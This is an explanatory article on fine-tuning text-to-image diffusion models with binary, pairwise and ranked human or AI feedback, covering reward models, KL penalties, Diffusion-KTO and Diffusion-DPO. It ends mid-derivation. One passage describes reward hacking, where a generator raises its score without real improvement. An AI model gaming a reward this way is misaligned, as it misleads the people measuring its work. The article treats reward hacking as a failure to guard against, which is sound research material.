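# Fine-tuning text-to-image diffusion models with human feedback: binary, ranked and AI-generated signals

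## How a judgment about an image can change a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open example. Engineers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. They can then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training that adjusts the finished weights (the numbers that determine what the network does) toward a narrower aim. If the aim is pictures that people like better, the training data can include feedback signals, which are judgments of one or more generated pictures by a person or another AI model. A training procedure uses these judgments to change the weights.

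### From noise to image

Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

At small $t$ the picture is almost intact, and at the last step $T$ almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt $c$, and it outputs a guess at the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error between the noise that went in and the noise that the network predicted, averaged over images, steps and random draws:

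$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

Different clean pictures can produce the same noisy one, so the best possible network under this loss outputs an average over all the noise that could have produced $x_t$ (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). Trying to jump from pure noise to a clean image in one step would therefore give a blurry average of many pictures. The sampler instead removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and runs the network again on the result. Early steps settle the layout and later ones fill in the detail. The original procedure typically needs 1,000 steps. Later samplers need far fewer, and *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 40.

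A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts the prompt into vectors that the denoising network takes as an extra input at every step. During the original training, each image's caption serves as the prompt. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) froze the text encoder and fine-tuned only the diffusion module, so the feedback changed the denoising but not how the prompt was encoded.

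### The missing probability

A language model gives an exact probability for each successive word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Many feedback methods for language models rely on this probability, raising it for good answers and lowering it for bad ones.

With a diffusion model, each single step has an exact probability, because the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose centre comes from the network's output. The finished image does not. Infinitely many sequences of noisy intermediate pictures could have ended in the same image, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

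$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

This integral has no known closed form. The denoising loss corresponds only to a bound on the log-probability. A formula does exist for a deterministic variant of the sampler, but Lai and colleagues describe it as computationally intensive, and gradients passed through the whole chain of steps may vanish or explode. Every fine-tuning method therefore has to use a substitute: the bound, the probabilities of the individual steps, or a procedure that needs no probability.

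### Why captioned web images are not enough

A low denoising loss means that the model imitates its training pictures well, given their captions, but not necessarily that it makes what people want. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out that likelihood is a poor proxy for visual quality, and that versions of the loss that follow likelihood more strictly often give worse pictures. Captions also tend to name the main subject and skip the background, and they hardly ever mention some properties. Black and colleagues give the example of file size, which users can't request in a prompt because captions rarely mention it.

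The prompts differ too. Xu and colleagues observe that the web data are noisy and do not match what users type. They list the usual results, including wrong counts and attributes, malformed limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. The failures are uneven. Lee and colleagues had raters judge about 27,500 images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had made from very simple prompts, such as a dog of a given colour or a given number of dogs. The raters marked 70.4% of the colour images as good, 66.9% of the background images and only 34.4% of the counting images. The absolute percentages mean little because the data had gone through class balancing, but the gap between counting and the other categories is informative.

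### Reward model, reference model and KL penalty

People cannot look at every image that a training run produces. A reward model stands in for them: a network $r(c, x)$ that takes a prompt and an image and returns a score meant to predict human judgment. With yes-or-no labels, the simplest way to fit one is to push the score toward 1 for good images and toward 0 for bad ones. With choices between two images, the standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that the first image wins:

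$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x_w) - r(c, x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the probabilities computed from them match the recorded choices. These probabilities depend only on the difference between two images' scores, so adding ten points to every image's score for a given prompt doesn't change them. The fitted model can therefore rank two images, but its scores have no built-in threshold between acceptable and unacceptable.

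A reward model is also only an approximation, and it is least reliable on pictures unlike those it was fitted to. A generator under strong pressure to score well may drift toward exactly such pictures. The score then rises without the improvement it was meant to measure, which is reward hacking. The usual guard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning, together with a penalty for moving away from it:

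$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c, x)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. To compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, take the ratio of the probability $\pi_\theta$ assigns to an image to the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ assigns to it, then average the logarithm of this ratio over images generated by $\pi_\theta$. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes $\pi_\theta$ for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

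This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(x \mid c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$. If two images are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-reward image becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as probable with $\beta = 0.1$. Lai and colleagues associate small values of $\beta$ with less diversity, unstable training and a greater risk of reward hacking, and large values with safe but limited gains. The solution also implies that the ideal fine-tuned model only re-weights images that the reference model could already generate.

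Methods for diffusion models apply the penalty to the whole path of denoising steps because no one can compute the probability of a finished image. At each step, the old and new models give Gaussians of the same width, so the divergence between them is proportional to the squared difference between their noise predictions, which takes little computation. Some methods don't keep a frozen copy of the old model. Lee and colleagues instead kept training on 625,000 ordinary captioned pictures alongside the judged ones, which also holds the model near its starting point.

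### The form of the judgment and the judge

Binary and ranked are forms of feedback, and a person or an AI model can give feedback in any form. Anyone planning a fine-tuning run therefore has to choose both how many images the judge considers at once and whether the judge is a person or a model.

Most of the combinations have a well-known example. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The resulting public dataset has the same name, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal preferences to the histories of its 631 most active users. Diffusion-DPO learns from pairs of images, and the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the human choices with AI-generated feedback.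 Black and colleagues got AI feedback from LLaVA, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a general model that takes both images and text as input.

| Form of the judgment | A person judges | A model judges |
|---|---|---|
| One image | Raters mark an image "good" or "bad" for its match to the prompt (Lee and colleagues) | LLaVA describes an image, and a text-similarity measure compares the description with the prompt (Black and colleagues) |
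| Two images | Users pick the better image or declare a tie (Kirstain and colleagues) | A model picks the better image (AI-feedback variant of Diffusion-DPO) |
| Three or more images | Annotators put 4 to 9 images in order (Xu and colleagues) | A reward model scores 64 images for one prompt, which puts them in order (Xu and colleagues) |

The last cell needs a qualification because Xu and colleagues used the ordering of 64 images to select the best picture, not to train the generator, though the ordering could also be used for training. Both their reward model and LLaVA produce AI-generated signals in the sense that no person looked at the image in question. But the reward model had learned human preferences from rankings, whereas LLaVA gave its descriptions without any new human labels.

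Feedback can be converted from one form to another, mostly from rankings to pairs and from pairs to binary labels. A ranking of $k$ images without ties contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of nine images yields 36. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) converts pairs to binary labels by counting every Pick-a-Pic image that won at least once as desirable and all others as undesirable, which gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. This causes some distortion, since an image that beat a single very bad one now counts as desirable. Binary labels often can't be converted back into pairs, because they don't show which of two "good" images is better. A model that returns a numerical score avoids this problem, because its scores can be thresholded to give binary labels, compared to give pairwise preferences, or sorted to give rankings.

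### Three routes to the weights

Weighted or filtered supervised training changes the training procedure the least. The model generates images, a judge or a reward model scores them, and training continues with the usual denoising loss, weighting each image by its score. Black and colleagues describe two common weightings, the exponential of the reward and a cut-off that keeps only images above a threshold. The method is simple and stable, but the denoising loss is only a proxy for the true log-probability, so by their account the method maximises the reward very approximately. Because these weights are never negative, the model largely ignores bad images instead of moving away from them.

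A direct preference loss drops the reward model. It starts from the exact solution given above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \text{a constant that depends only on } c$$

This is the implicit reward, the score implied by how much more likely the fine-tuned model makes an image than the reference model does. In a comparison of two images for the same prompt the constant cancels, and the generator can be fitted to the recorded choices as if it were itself the reward model. Denoising errors replace the missing probabilities. In the notation of *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), with $w$ for the preferred image and $l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

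$$-\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\mathcal{L}^w_\theta - \mathcal{L}^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (\mathcal{L}^l_\theta - \mathcal{L}^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

The loss falls when the new model denoises the preferred image better than the frozen copy does, or the rejected image worse. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) derives a similar loss by treating each denoising step as a decision, and Li and colleagues adapt the idea to likes and dislikes of single images.

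The remaining route optimises a reward model's score during generation. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an image, receives a score, and then makes each denoising step that led to a high score more probable. This works because the probability of each step, unlike that of the finished image, can be calculated exactly. The score can come from any source, even a measure of file size. If the reward model is differentiable, training can instead use backpropagation, which computes how a small change in the image would alter the score and carries that information back through the denoising steps into the weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) and Xu and colleagues both do this. Li and colleagues object that backpropagation takes a great deal of memory, so such methods must cover only some of the steps or restrict the weight updates. Both reinforcement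 learning and backpropagation need a steady supply of new images and optimise the score directly, so any flaw in the reward model matters more than it does in the other routes.

How a judgment is used to train the model is largely a separate choice from what form the judgment takes and who or what makes it. For example, the same human choices between two images can be used in a direct preference loss, or they can train a reward model that then guides reinforcement learning.

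### The models and scores in published comparisons

Much of the published evidence on feedback comes from three generators in the Stable Diffusion family, none of them recent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) is the small open model that both Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues fine-tuned. Stable Diffusion XL, or SDXL (2023), is a larger successor that makes higher-resolution pictures. Stable Diffusion 3, or SD3 (2024), uses a transformer and predicts a direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself.

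Researchers usually judge the results with automatic scores, several of which are reward models. Kirstain and colleagues measured how often five of these scores agreed with the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, giving half a point when either the user or the score, but not both, indicated a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8% and human experts scored 68.0%. The right-hand column shows SDXL's average score on Pick-a-Pic prompts, as reported in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025).

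| Score | What it is | Agreement with users | SDXL average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Similarity of image and prompt according to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions | 60.8% | 0.361 |
| Aesthetic predictor | A linear model on CLIP's image features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings; it ignores the prompt | 56.8% | 5.99 |
| ImageReward | A reward model fitted to expert rankings | 61.1% | 0.511 |
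| HPS (Human Preference Score) | A model fitted to human choices between images | 66.7% | 0.266 |
| PickScore | A CLIP model fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic choices | 70.5% | 0.220 |

The 66.7% figure is for the first version of HPS. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced the second version, and *HPSv3* (2025) reports that the data for that version comprises 798,000 choices over 434,000 images.

PickScore leads partly because its training data came from the same application as the test data. On the test set of Xu and colleagues, ImageReward agreed with the annotators 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for CLIP. The scores also have no common unit, so many papers report a win rate, which is the share of prompts for which one model's image scores higher than another's. The win rate doesn't measure how much higher the images score.

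## Yes-or-no labels on single images

A binary label marks a single image as, for example, good or bad, or liked or disliked. There are two main ways to train on such labels. Lee and colleagues fit a reward model to the labels, then train the generator on images weighted by that model's score. Li and colleagues' method, Diffusion-KTO, uses the labels directly in the generator's loss, without a reward model.

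### Good and bad labels for colour, count and background

Lee and colleagues chose prompts that made it fairly clear what the picture should show. They combined everyday objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds, which gave 2,774 prompts such as "two blue dogs in the forest". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated up to 60 images for each prompt. Two people labelled the images, viewing three for the same prompt at a time. They marked each one good or bad for its match to the prompt and skipped any they found hard to judge.

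| Prompts | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |
| All, as published | 27,528 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 5.0% |
| All, weighted by number of images | 27,528 | 42.6% | 52.9% | 4.6% |

The last row is a recalculation that doesn't match the published total. Class balancing may explain the difference, but the category rows are safer to use.

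The reward model takes CLIP's numerical summaries of the image and the prompt, passes them through a small two-layer network, and returns a score between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for good and $y = 0$ for bad, its first loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - r(c, x))^2\big]$$

This loss is lowest when the score equals the average label. If raters would accept a certain kind of image 40% of the time, the best score for it is 0.4.

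A second loss gets more out of each "good" label. For every image marked good, a program writes altered versions of the prompt, so that "red dog" becomes "blue dog" or "green dog". The reward model must then pick out the original prompt $c_{i'}$ among all $N$ versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\exp\big(r(c_{i'}, x)/T\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(r(c_j, x)/T\big)}\right]$$

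Here $T$ is a temperature, set to 2, not the number of denoising steps. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pc}}$. The second term lowers the score when the same image is paired with a wrong prompt, and these mismatched pairs needed no human labels. On prompts with objects absent from the labelled data, the reward model picked the image that people preferred about 80% of the time, more often than the CLIP score did. Removing the second term reduced accuracy, as did halving the number of images per prompt.

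The generator then trains on this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{model}}}\big[-r(c, x) \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

The first average is over generated images and the second is over captioned web pictures. In practice, the denoising loss replaces $-\log p_\theta$, and $\beta$ is the weight on the web pictures, not on a KL penalty. A generated image with a score of 0.9 has nine times the weight of one with a score of 0.1, but even the low-scoring image makes the generator slightly more likely to produce similar images. Because the weights come from the reward model and not directly from the raters, Lee and colleagues could train on 16,000 unlabelled images as well as the 23,000 labelled ones.

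### A better match to the prompt, at some cost to the picture

For the main test, nine raters compared images from the fine-tuned and original models on each of 120 prompts. Half of the prompts used objects that were not in the labelled data. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine raters judged that the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. Counting, one of the original model's weakest areas, improved most. On prompts with objects from the labelled data, the fine-tuned model's images won 69.4% of comparisons on counting, 58.9% on colour and 53.3% on background.

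Lee and colleagues report a mild loss of image fidelity: the original model won 15% of fidelity comparisons and the fine-tuned model won 10%. This loss is less certain than the gain in prompt alignment, because on prompts with familiar objects the fine-tuned images won more fidelity comparisons than they lost in all three categories, though the results varied very widely.

The trade-off is clearer in automatic measurements such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better.

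| Training data | FID | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Plus unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Plus captioned web pictures | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled FID. Adding the web pictures reversed much of that increase, though not all of it, without lowering the reward. The reward scores are weaker evidence than the human votes because the same reward model also weighted the training examples.

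Some images from the fine-tuned model had oversaturated colours or duplicated objects, and images for the same prompt were sometimes less varied than before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues suspect that oversaturated images had scored well in the training set. Raters had mainly checked whether the image matched the prompt, so they could rate a picture of a red dog as good even if its colours were garish. The researchers suggest asking raters to look for more kinds of failure.

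The researchers also tried using the reward model without fine-tuning. The original generator made 16 images per prompt, and they kept the four with the highest scores. Compared with four random images, these won at least seven of nine votes on alignment for 46% of queries, nearly the same as the 50% from fine-tuning, with no loss of fidelity. In a direct comparison, the fine-tuned model led on alignment by 20% to 10% but trailed on fidelity by 3% to 20%. Much of the labels' benefit was therefore available without changing the generator's weights. However, this method generates four times as many images for every request and does not improve the generator itself.

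*DPOK* (2023) addressed oversaturated images by replacing the reweighted loss with reinforcement learning and adding a KL penalty. The penalty worked better with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, and the model reached high rewards while keeping its image quality. This suggests that some of the damage in the earlier experiment came from the training procedure rather than the binary labels.

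### Utility against a reference point

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people value an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, such as their present wealth, rather than by its absolute size. *KTO* (2024) turned this idea into a loss for language models. The loss needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output, and in the paper's experiments it matched or outperformed methods trained on preferences.

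Li and colleagues adapted the loss to diffusion models by applying it to single denoising steps, which avoids the missing probability of the finished image. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, the implicit reward for one step is

$$r_t = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\big]$$

It is positive when the model in training gives that step a higher probability than the frozen copy does. Training then maximises the average utility:

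$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(v)\big], \qquad v = w\,(r_t - Q_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference point $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures how far the new model has drifted from the frozen copy overall. Li and colleagues estimate it from a batch of unrelated images and replace negative estimates with zero. The sign $w$ is $+1$ for a liked image and $-1$ for a disliked one, and $U$ is an increasing function that converts the result into utility.

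A pairwise loss compares the implicit rewards of the two images in a pair. For a single image, the loss compares the implicit reward with the reference point instead. A liked image counts as a gain only if the model has raised its probability by more than the general drift.

Suppose an image has an implicit reward of 1.0 and the reference point is 0.4, a difference of 0.6. With the sigmoid curve, the utility is $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$ if the label is "like" and $\sigma(-0.6) \approx 0.35$ if it is "dislike". Training can raise the disliked image's utility only by making the image less likely. If its implicit reward fell to $-1.0$, for example, its utility would be $\sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5,000, so these rewards correspond to tiny changes in the model. An implicit reward of 1.0 means a log-ratio of only 0.0002 at that step.

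### Three utility curves

Prospect theory doesn't specify which curve suits image labels, so Li and colleagues compared three. The curve's slope determines how strongly an image changes the weights. The value $v$ is strongly negative when the model is still inconsistent with the label and strongly positive when it already fits the label.

| Curve | Formula | Slope at $v=-4$ | Slope at $v=0$ | Slope at $v=4$ |
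|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | $\log \sigma(v)$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Risk-seeking | $-\log \sigma(-v)$ | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Kahneman–Tversky | $\sigma(v)$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The loss-averse curve gives the most weight to images where the model disagrees with the label, which helps if the label is right but does harm if the rater clicked the wrong button. The risk-seeking curve gives the most weight to images where the model already agrees with the label. The Kahneman–Tversky curve gives the most weight to undecided cases and almost none to either extreme, which Li and colleagues give as the reason it copes better with noisy and contradictory preferences. However, it also gives little weight to correct labels that the model has trouble fitting, because it doesn't distinguish them from mistaken ones.

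A toy experiment shows the difference using points on a plane instead of images. The researchers pretrained small diffusion models on points scattered around (0.5, 0.8), then fine-tuned them with desirable points around (0.3, 0.8) and undesirable points around (0.3, 0.6). These two clusters were tighter and overlapped at their edges. The researchers then sampled 3,500 points from each fine-tuned model. The loss-averse model avoided the undesirable cluster so strongly that it also strayed from the desirable one. The risk-seeking model reached the desirable cluster but still produced some undesirable points, much like ordinary fine-tuning on the desirable points alone. The Kahneman–Tversky model best balanced reaching the desirable cluster with avoiding the undesirable one, and the same curve gave the highest PickScore when the researchers repeated the comparison with images.

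### Training and results of Diffusion-KTO

The likes and dislikes for Diffusion-KTO came from the converted Pick-a-Pic pairs. Labeling an image desirable if it won at least one comparison worked better than requiring it to win every one. Only about a quarter of the images were desirable under the looser rule, so the researchers drew 80% of each training batch from them and 20% from the rest. This made any given desirable image about 12 times as likely to enter a batch as any given undesirable one. The original KTO loss can also handle imbalance by giving desirable and undesirable examples separate weights, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains in a study of diffusion models that generate text.

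Human judges preferred the model fine-tuned with Diffusion-KTO to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of comparisons. The study was fairly small, with 300 responses on 100 prompts. Judges also preferred the Diffusion-KTO model in 72% of comparisons with a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images alone. The undesirable images seem to have helped, although the two models were also trained with different losses.

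Automatic scores suggest that fine-tuning improved the images' looks more than how well they matched their prompts. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the fine-tuned model beat the original 86.0% of the time on the aesthetic predictor and 62.0% of the time on CLIP. On PartiPrompts, a separate collection of test prompts, it won 74.2% and 53.8% of the time. It also scored higher on PickScore for 85.2% of Pick-a-Pic prompts, but PickScore was trained on choices from the same dataset, so it is not an independent check. Fine-tuning also raised the share of images that a safety filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, from 4.4% to 5.4% on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Li and colleagues link this to the content of the dataset.

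The experiment is better evidence about the loss than about the binary labels people would give, because nobody had judged whether a Pick-a-Pic image was acceptable on its own. Li and colleagues report that Diffusion-KTO beats Diffusion-DPO, which trains on the pairs themselves, while *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its pairwise method beats Diffusion-KTO. Neither result shows how either approach would compare with training on a large set of real single-image judgments.

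The later work covered here has not filled this gap. *CompAlign* (2025) uses the Diffusion-KTO objective to improve pictures with several objects and relations, but its binary labels come from an automated check. The paper also adds images from two stronger generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL-E 3, to the training data.

### An absolute level, without degrees

A genuine binary label records whether an image is good or bad in absolute terms, which a choice between two images does not. On the counting prompts of Lee and colleagues, raters marked 61% of images as bad, so about 37% of pairs would contain two bad images if the ratings were independent. A person asked to choose the better image in such a pair would still pick one, and a pairwise loss would train the model to favour it over the other. With binary labels, Diffusion-KTO trains the model to make both less likely.

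After training, a reward model fitted to good and bad labels can also flag a batch in which every image is probably unacceptable, so that the system can try again. A model fitted only to comparisons can't do this, because comparisons don't show whether either image is acceptable. Binary labels don't require a second image, so a prompt with only one image still yields usable data.

Yes-or-no labels don't record differences within each class, so a barely acceptable image and an excellent one both get a 1. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this can hurt results. In this method, a person looks at a batch of images during training, marks the good ones and picks a single best one. A small network learns to place good images close to the best one and bad images further away. Each image's similarity to the best one then becomes a graded reward for reinforcement learning.

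The test prompt was "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water". The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded about 41% of the time. After 512 human labels, the model trained with the graded reward reached 91%, while the model trained with a reward of 1 for every good image and 0 for every bad one reached 78%. Each figure comes from 200 images.

The 13-point gap overstates the effect of discarding degrees of quality, because the graded version also used the choice of the best image. When Hiranaka and colleagues measured similarity to the average of all the good images, success was 82%, compared with 78% for the plain binary reward. With 200 images per setting, that difference could be chance. Most of the graded version's advantage seems to have come from knowing which image was best, which is already a small step toward ranking. The plain binary reward still nearly doubled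 the success rate.

The method worked on other narrow tasks too. Success increased from 35% to 81% for a blue rose in a vase, and from 42% to 75% for a black cat inside a cardboard box. But each model learned from labels on one prompt, and the person who labelled the training images also judged the results. These results show that a model can fit one person's standard for one prompt, which is easier than satisfying a population of users.

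It is harder to get many raters to share a standard. Suppose two people rank ten images identically by quality, but one accepts the top seven and the other only the top three. They would agree on all 45 possible pairs but disagree on four of the ten binary labels. A reward model trained on both people's labels would give the four middle images a score of about 0.5, the same as images that each rater was unsure about.

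Differences in strictness between raters cause more trouble if the raters handle different prompts. If a strict rater labels all the cats and a lenient one all the dogs, the reward model may learn that cat pictures are worse. Having several people label some of the same images reveals such differences, and asking a narrow question reduces them. Lee and colleagues chose binary feedback because a question such as whether a picture contains three dogs has a fairly clear answer. They expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts. Their binary labels may still have been partly relative, since raters saw three images together and a mediocre picture can look acceptable beside a poor one.

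### Likes and other logged reactions

Li and colleagues argue for binary feedback in large part because websites already hold enormous numbers of reactions to single images. Developers can collect likes at no cost, but the people who leave them aren't answering a question the developer asked. People can like a picture because of its subject or the person who posted it, and someone who scrolls past may dislike the image, not care about it, or not have noticed it.

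Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024) show in *Social Reward* how much work it takes to turn such logs into labels. They used data from Picsart, an image-editing platform whose users can reuse, or "remix", one another's pictures. Over ten months, they took the top 1% of generated images by number of remixes as positive examples, along with any image remixed by one of 174 influential users.

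Negative examples were harder to define because most images on such a platform get little attention. An image with no remixes counted as a negative only if enough people had seen it. To set the threshold, the researchers counted the views each remixed image had received before its first remix and took the 99th percentile. Almost all remixed images had their first remix before reaching that many views, so it is reasonable to treat an image that passed the threshold without a remix as a "no".

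All the pictures appeared under a single Picsart profile, so an author's followers could not inflate the count. The researchers also turned the logged reactions into pairs by matching each popular image with an unpopular one that had the same prompt and had been seen by a similar number of people. This matching removes much of the bias, but it gives up one of the main advantages of binary data, that each image can be used on its own.

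The final dataset had 1.7 million images and reactions from 1.5 million users. The most active 10% of users made about 40% of the remixes, while the least active half made about 30%. A model trained on the totals therefore leans toward the taste of frequent editors, and people who look at images without editing them have no influence on it.

Why people react to an image matters as much as how many do. A remix means that the image was useful as material for another picture. Prompts for backgrounds, flowers, interiors and fashion were more common in the Picsart data than in Pick-a-Pic or ImageReward. The CLIP score identified the more popular of two images only 51.9% of the time, close to chance, so popularity was almost unrelated to how well an image matched its prompt by that measure. A reward model trained on the remix data reached 69.7%.

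Isajanyan and colleagues then used that reward model to choose training images for Stable Diffusion 2.1. On general prompts, the fine-tuned model beat the original 75.6% of the time on their own score and 71.2% of the time on the aesthetic predictor, but only 43.8% of the time on CLIP. The average CLIP score fell only slightly, from 0.280 to 0.278, but the drop is consistent with the source of the labels. The researchers suggest that users may accept a weaker match to the prompt if the image is better suited to editing.

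Newer logs record more about individuals. *ImageGem* (2025) contains interactions from September 2023 to January 2025 between 57,000 users and 242,000 generative models, many of them customised by the users. It keeps each person's history separate, so developers can avoid treating the most active users as typical. The data are still observational. People could react only to what they came across, and a missing reaction is ambiguous unless the log also shows what each person saw.

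## Choices between two images

When a person chooses between two images, both are on the screen, so we know what else they saw, which we don't know for a like on a website. Pick-a-Pic is the main public collection of such choices.

### How Pick-a-Pic collected its pairs

Kirstain and colleagues publicised their web application on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Anyone with a Gmail or Discord account could use it. After each choice, the application kept the chosen image and replaced the other with a new one. The user then chose again, and this continued until they changed the prompt.

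The researchers had first tried three layouts: four images without a tie option, two images without one, and two images with one. The last kept users most engaged and produced the most agreement between raters. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two images in a pair could come from different models or from the same model at different settings.

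The application initially limited each user to 1,000 interactions. The researchers banned people who judged implausibly fast, ran several copies of the application at once or generated sexual content.

The users had come to make pictures, not to work as paid annotators, and each judged images for a prompt they had written themselves. This matters because users rarely put everything they want into a prompt. The "human experts" who predicted users' choices with only 68.0% accuracy were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they saw the prompt and images without knowing what the user had in mind. The choices evidently depended in part on things that were not in the prompt or the images.

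Published counts of the pairs differ, mainly because some include ties. Kirstain and colleagues had gathered 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users by the time of their paper, but their experiments used an earlier, filtered set of 583,747. Later methods mostly train on the second release. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) counts 959,040 training pairs in it. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues) reports 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts after removing ties, which it puts at about 12% of the data. The two counts differ by 107,747 pairs, or 11.2% of the larger count, so ties probably explain nearly all the gap. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of about 900,000.

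The number of pairs overstates the amount of separate evidence because winning images stay on screen and appear in several comparisons. The 959,040 pairs would contain about 1.9 million images if each pair had used two new ones, but Wu and colleagues count only 1,029,802. Li and colleagues found 237,530 images that had won at least once, so each won between three and four untied comparisons on average.

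### From choices to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one image is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, each image has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Gaps add up, so if image A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A should be chosen over C 88% of the time. The model can't represent a cycle in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

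Training fits the scores by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(c, x_w) - r(c, x_l)\big)$ over the recorded choices. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues kept the ties and treated each as half a win for both images, which pulls their scores together. They also gave less weight to pairs from prompts with many pairs, so that a few prompts would not dominate training. Fine-tuning CLIP took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

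### Deriving the Diffusion-DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), originally a method for language models, skips the separate reward model. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. The derivation starts from the reward objective with its KL penalty. For any model $\pi$, this objective satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(c, x)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(c) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

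where

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(c, x)/\beta}$$

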